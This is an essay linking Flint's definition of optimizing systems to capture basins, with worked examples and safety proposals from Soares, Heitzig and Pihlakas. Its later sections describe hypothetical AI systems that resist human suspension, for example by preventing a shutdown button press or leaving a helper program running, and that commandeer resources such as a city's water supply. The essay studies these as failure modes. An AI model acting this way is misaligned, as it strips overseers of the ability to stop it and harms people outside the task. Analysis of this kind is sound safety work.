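Flint's simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two. The program starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. If someone changes the guess to 2 while the program runs, the next guesses are 1.2, 1.334 and so on, so the program still approaches the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

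Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, which is too large. The slope is zero at 0, so a guess of 0 never changes. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, which also minimizes the function. With this step size, a guess of 3 moves to −1.2 and then also ends up at −√2, while a guess of 4 leads to numbers that keep growing in magnitude.

Another of Flint's examples is a team of people in a sealed chamber with food, power, building materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it the next day. Flint treats the builders and the bricks as one physical system and doesn't ask which part does the optimizing. This avoids Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether a liver optimizes its owner's income, since the income would stop without the liver.

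A sealed chamber eventually runs out of food and power, and then the tendency to build houses disappears. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the tendency to last only until some time T. But the builders' goal has an end and their supplies are limited, so it seems better to include both in the description.

For the builders, C contains the states in which the house matches the blueprint. K contains the states in which nobody is injured, the trees on the site are still standing and there is food left. The purpose is achievable if the present state is in Capt(K,C). Flint's essay doesn't use capture basins, and Aubin's notes on them concern differential equations, so this translation combines ideas from different fields.

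### A budget as part of the state

A budget can enter the problem as an extra state variable, as the deadline did. Let y be the amount left, which falls at the rate at which the system spends:

y' = −cost(x,u), with y ≥ 0

The constraints now include y ≥ 0, so a system that overspends leaves the constraint set. The fuel in the driver's tank was a budget of this kind, and so is the time left before a deadline.

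The main numerical example is x' = x − x³ + u, with u between −0.2 and 0.2, K from −0.5 to 1.5 and C from 0.9 to 1.1. Here the cost is the size of the push, |u|, and the table shows the budget the system needs to reach C.

| Starting state | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| above 0 | none |
| 0 | any amount above 0 |
| −0.1 | just over 0.138 |
| −0.15 | just over 0.272 |
| −0.2 | just over 0.694 |
| −0.209 or below | no budget is enough |

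Below 0, pushing upward at full strength uses the least budget. A weaker push uses less per unit of time, but the climb against the downward drift takes so much longer that it uses more in total. Above 0, the drift carries the system the rest of the way without using any budget. From −0.1, the exact budget needed to reach 0 is about 0.138. With exactly that amount, the system reaches 0 and stays there forever with no budget left.

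The edge of the affordable region is the graph of a cost function, and Aubin proves a general result about such graphs. Suppose the system may stop at any time, and stopping at state x adds a cost S(x). Let L(x) be the lowest total cost from x, the running cost plus the stopping cost, over all evolutions and stopping times. Then the region on and above the graph of L is the capture basin of the region on and above the graph of S, for the enlarged system of x and y.

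If the system starts at x with budget y, then the remaining budget at time t is y minus the spending so far. The pair of state and remaining budget is in the target exactly when that budget covers the fee S(x(t)), meaning that spending plus fee is at most y. So if some evolution attains the lowest total, then some evolution succeeds if and only if that total is at most y.

For example, a contractor with d days of work left pays 300 a day, but can at any time pay another firm a fee of 1,000 to finish the job. The lowest total cost is the smaller of 300d and 1,000, so a budget of 900 is enough with three days left but not with four. Aubin's rule is to stop when the fee first equals the lowest total. With five days left, the contractor should therefore hire the other firm immediately, while with two days left, the contractor should keep working until the job is done and the fee is zero. Setting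 the fee to zero in C and to infinity everywhere else describes the plain goal of reaching C.

Aubin states the result for systems without controls and notes that the methods extend to systems with a choice of velocities. To get a unique cost function, he assumes that the cost grows without limit along every evolution, so every budget eventually runs out. This assumption fails in the numerical example because drifting adds no cost. As a result, several entries in the table read "just over" because no evolution attains the lowest total from those states.

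His equation, y' = −ay − cost, also has a term, −ay, for a budget that shrinks by itself. If the builders' food spoils at 5% a month, they eat 100 kg a month and the house takes ten months, they need about 1,297 kg at the start instead of 1,000. A store of 1,400 kg lasts about 10.6 months, so the team can lose about half a month of work to sabotage and still finish, but not a whole month. In this way a budget quantifies Flint's robustness to perturbations.

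With two budgets, such as time and cost, there may be no single route that minimizes both. From −0.1 in the numerical example, the fastest route takes 2.8 units of time and costs about 0.55, while a route that costs only 0.2, all of it at the start, takes about 4.3. Whether the purpose is achievable therefore depends on both limits together. Each further budget also adds a variable to the computation, which already grows exponentially with the number of variables.

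### What the description adds

Under Flint's definition, the system is never finished, so a tree at its full height still tends towards that height. The definition of a capture basin includes an arrival time, after which the system need not stay in the target or satisfy the constraints, unless the target is restricted to states in which the system can remain.

The definition of a basin of attraction also places no conditions on the route. If builders fell every tree on the site for timber and still end up with the house, the basin includes their starting state. The constraint set K in a capture basin excludes that route.

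The capture basin treats all routes that stay in K and reach the target equally. From −0.1 with a budget of 0.6, the fast route arrives with about 0.05 left and the slower one with 0.4 left. An optimal-control problem would have to choose between them by assigning a weight to time. The capture basin leaves the choice open, so one can make it later on other grounds, such as a preference for the route that leaves more margin.

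The purpose can't be met from −0.2 with a budget of 0.5. A system that maximizes a score would still produce its highest-scoring attempt, and an observer might not notice that the attempt had no chance. The capture basin shows that every attempt fails, and the cost function shows that the budget is about 0.19 too small. Whoever set the purpose can then raise the budget, relax a constraint or give up. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these to choose or what the system should do in the meantime.

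### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capture basin describes what could happen. If the builders go on strike but the food and materials are untouched, the site is still in the capture basin of the finished house, though we wouldn't say it is tending towards a house. Flint's definition is about tendencies, so it describes purposes better on this point.

The remedy is to hold the policy fixed and count only the states from which it succeeds. In the numerical example, a controller that never pushes fails from the states in the capture basin at or below 0. If the policy is unknown, the absorption basin gives the states from which every policy would succeed.

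A policy's set of successful starting states still doesn't show that the system is aiming at anything, since a ball in a valley also has one. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny change, such as a new number in a robot's memory, would make it converge just as reliably on a different target. A ball in a valley has no such number to change. In the numerical example, a controller that always pushes towards a stored set point can be retargeted, but only to places where it can hold the system against the drift, which are the intervals from −1.088 to −0.879, from −0.209 to 0.209 and from 0.879 to 1.088.

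Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, make a similar distinction for living things. In their view, the conditions an organism needs to stay alive establish a norm, and whether its behaviour follows that norm is a separate question. They note that a bacterium can fail to swim towards sugar, while it makes little sense to say a planet has failed to follow its orbit.

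They model a very simple metabolism that can climb chemical gradients. The model has a viable region and a *precarious* one, where the system tends to die unless its surroundings change. They call the change that would bring it back to the viable region the *normative field*, and count behaviour as norm-following if its effect correlates positively with this field. The numerical example has a rough analogue. At −0.1 the drift is −0.099, so reaching the target requires an upward push of more than 0.099. A controller that pushes up follows the norm and one that pushes down violates it, although both start in the same capture basin.

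For Barandiaran and Egbert, a coffee machine's norms come from its designer or user, and only an organism's norms are its own. A purpose written as C and K also comes from a designer or user, unless the sets come from the system's own conditions of survival. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject even the organism's norms, arguing that attributing norms to agents outside any society leads to paradox and that dispositions can explain some living processes better. A policy's set of successful starting states is a disposition in this sense because it describes where the system would end up from each state, so one can use it without settling the dispute.

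One reviewer of Flint's essay thought that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this requirement, bacteria would count as optimizing for infection, and the risks from AI would fall into the same category as pandemics.

A similar objection applies to capture basins. Suppose it is unknown whether the controller's push works normally or in reverse, so that the system is either x' = x − x³ + u or x' = x − x³ − u. At −0.1 no policy that depends only on x can work in both cases, because one needs an upward push and the other a downward one. A controller with a memory can try u = 0.2 for 0.1 units of time and observe the result. If the push is reversed, the system falls to about −0.13 and can still recover. At −0.2 the controller would have to detect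 the reversal within about 0.02 units of time. A capture basin computed for a known system therefore includes states from which a controller that has to learn the system may leave the basin before it has learned enough.

### How small must a target be?

If the target C is large enough, everything reaches it, and every system seems to have a purpose. The wiki page *Defining optimization* says that the field of agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. One difficulty is that after any system runs, one can claim that its exact outcome was the target. The page compares this to inventing a utility function to fit a given sequence of choices, so that those choices maximize it. According to the page, this isn't a serious challenge, but a good definition should clarify it.

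Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin. The standard test case is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but which nobody wants to call an optimizer. Flint takes the target and the basin to be the same set, the states with all the water inside the bottle, so the bottle is not an optimizing system. The universe drifts towards disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so at best it is an extremely weak optimizing system.

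Comments under the essay raise several objections to this condition. A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that nothing fixes how large the basin should be. For example, a bottle in a sealed room might have a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. This is an optimizing system if the basin includes the states with water elsewhere in the room, but not if it includes only the states with all the water in the bottle, although the bottle behaves the same way in both descriptions.

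Another commenter pointed out that the basin can be made as large as one likes by adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. For example, adding ten on-off switches makes the basin 1,024 times larger without changing the size of the target. A third commenter thought the condition was too strict because it excludes a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, since the target and the basin are then the same set.

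Some commenters wanted to replace the target with a utility function, partly because a goal such as travelling as fast as possible has no destination. Flint worried that any system would then count as an optimizer under some ordering of states. Later in the discussion, Flint came to think that a version with preferences might work if it had a measure of how tightly those preferences constrain the system, but nobody in the thread produced such a measure.

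Capture basins can be used to test whether a purpose can guide a choice, without comparing sizes. Every choice fails outside the capture basin and every choice succeeds inside the absorption basin, so the purpose can only guide a choice at states in the capture basin but outside the absorption basin. In the numerical example, these are the states between −0.209 and 0.9. A capped bottle has no control, so its two basins coincide and this set of states is empty. Adding ten switches changes the size of the set but not whether it is empty. The chess set passes the test if someone can knock it over or protect it, and if the goal has an end, such as keeping it in place until noon.

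The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a control, which Flint deliberately avoided. A tree has no obvious control, so it fails the test, although it is one of Flint's clearest examples of an optimizing system. For the builders, the result depends on whether striking is one of their available choices.

Someone can also pass the test by choosing the target after seeing the outcome. If a controller happens to stop at 0.15, the target [0.14, 0.16] passes as easily as any other. Perturbations help to expose such targets. Flint's example is a billiard table with balls in motion. If someone moves one ball, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so the system was not tending towards the first one. If the target is chosen before the run and the system still reaches it after several pushes, that is much better evidence of a purpose. Even then, the observer must judge whether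 the target is a natural thing to want.

### Harms missing from the constraints

A capture basin accounts only for the harms that K excludes. In the talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a program that scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and looks for the action with the highest expected score. The score leaves out much that Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop (−10) or a death (−1,000,000).

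Soares also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often set the others to extreme values.

A basin without a constraint on the floor has the same limitation. Suppose the cauldron holds 100 litres and the broom has 20 minutes. Buckets deliver 4 litres a minute, while a hose delivers 10 and spills another 2 on the floor. Buckets alone would deliver only 80 litres in time, so the broom must use the hose for at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, spilling at least 6.7 litres. If the amount of water on the floor is not a state variable, the starting state is in the basin and the result does not show the spill.

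One can add a spill allowance as a second budget. The state is in the basin with an allowance of 10 litres but not with 5, which makes the conflict visible. But somebody has to think of limiting spills on the floor first, and each further concern adds to the computation.

Dropping the maximization removes part of the danger, because someone can then choose a gentler plan without giving up any part of the stated purpose. With 25 minutes available, the broom can fill the cauldron with buckets and spill nothing, whereas a system that maximizes speed would use the hose and spill 20 litres. Both plans satisfy the capture-basin description, so it doesn't favour the spill, but it doesn't prevent it either.

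### Maximizing the probability of success

Soares explains why the broom's purpose is open-ended even though its score has an upper limit and gives no credit for extra buckets. The broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise the probability a little further. Mickey wanted the broom to "not try too hard", but maximizing the expected score gives it a reason to keep trying.

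A purpose described with a capture basin also becomes unbounded when disturbances are random and the controller maximizes the probability of reaching C before leaving K. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cauldron is not full, and each inspection and top-up halves that chance. The maximizing policy never stops inspecting, because each inspection raises the probability of success. If the policy only has to meet a required probability, the broom can stop at once when the requirement is 99%, and after four inspections when it is 99.99%.

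A threshold removes the incentive to continue past it but doesn't forbid continuing. A broom that takes over the city's water supply to reach 99.9999% has also met the 99% requirement. Any behavior the threshold is meant to prevent has to be ruled out by the constraint set K or by a budget.

It also leaves open when the requirement applies. Take the robot with the fragile part from an earlier section, with three steps and a required probability of 0.8. Three slow attempts can't break the part and succeed with probability 0.875, so they meet the requirement. After one failure, the two remaining slow attempts succeed with probability only 0.75. If the requirement applied only to the plan as a whole, the robot may carry on slowly. If it applies afresh at every step, the robot has to include the quick action, which can break the part. One way to comply is to make one more slow attempt and then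 use the quick action. This is the policy that maximizes the probability of success, so reapplying the requirement after each failure can bring back the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

Someone also has to choose the probability threshold, and setting it too high can be dangerous. Suppose the broom is sure to succeed unless a person suspends it first, which happens with probability 2%. Its 98% chance of success meets a threshold of 95%, so it has no reason to interfere, but it could meet a threshold of 99% only by preventing the suspension.

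One could add the suspended states to the target, but Soares finds that a similar change to the broom's score gives the broom a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button, depending on whether being suspended or filling the cauldron is easier. One could instead make a working button part of K, but Soares also worries that the definition of suspension may have loopholes. For example, the broom might count as suspended while a helper program it started carries on filling the cauldron. At the time of the talk, MIRI had no solution that met all its requirements, and a threshold does not provide one.

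### Aspirations and set points

Jobst Heitzig, who also worked on the classification of shelters and lakes, and his co-authors want to avoid maximization altogether. Their working hypothesis is that a very capable AI must not maximize any function that scores the state of the world. In their project SatisfIA, an agent's goal is an *aspiration*, a value that some quantity should equal on average. They point out that if the average only had to be at least that value, the agent could still maximize.

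In an example from Heitzig and co-authors, an agent shopping for apples can stay at home, walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys either three or six apples. The agent first computes the lowest and highest average number of apples it can get from each position. These are 3 and 6 at the market, 2 and 4 after choosing public transport, and 0 and 6 at home. Heitzig and co-authors prove that, if the agent's model is correct, it can meet an aspiration for the average exactly when that value lies between the lowest and highest averages at the starting position.

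Suppose the aspiration is 3 apples and the shopper takes public transport. The shopper makes up for the possible failure by aiming for an average of 4.5 at the market, and so buys 3 or 6 apples with equal probability. The shopper comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with probability 1/3, and the average is 3. Walking and buying one pack gives exactly 3 every time.

Both plans meet the aspiration, but only walking guarantees exactly three apples. With an aspiration of 5, the shopper can achieve an average of 5 by mixing the two purchases, but no plan guarantees exactly 5, so the capture basin for exactly 5 apples contains only the target itself. Averages can hide extremes, and Heitzig and co-authors warn that an agent told to restore the average global temperature by choosing at random between the two extreme policies might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Their method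 steers towards intermediate actions and allows extra criteria, such as keeping the result close to its average.

They also argue that a maximization goal usually leaves one best policy or a few equivalent ones, whereas a constraint on the outcome leaves a large set of acceptable policies. This argument applies to capture basins too. They use this freedom to look for safer behaviour, for example by limiting how much the agent changes its environment. The aspiration also accompanies the state and changes along the way, much like a budget.

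Roland Pihlakas proposes *homeostatic* goals, modelled on the way an organism regulates quantities such as its temperature. Each quantity has a set point or range, and both too much and too little count as failure. A surplus of one quantity doesn't make up for a shortage of another. For example, if food and water should each be between 40 and 60, an agent with 100 units of food and 10 of water averages 55 but misses both ranges.

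The target C is the box in which every quantity is within its range, and the agent should reach C and remain there. As in the previous section, the suitable starting states are Capt(K, Viab(C)). A homeostatic goal is bounded in amount, because the agent has nothing more to gain while every quantity is in range, but it is not bounded in time, because the agent never finishes. If the agent also maximizes the probability of staying in range forever, it has the same reason as the broom to stockpile and to guard against increasingly unlikely shortages. A homeostatic goal therefore needs a threshold too, and an end date if the probability of staying in range falls towards zero over time.
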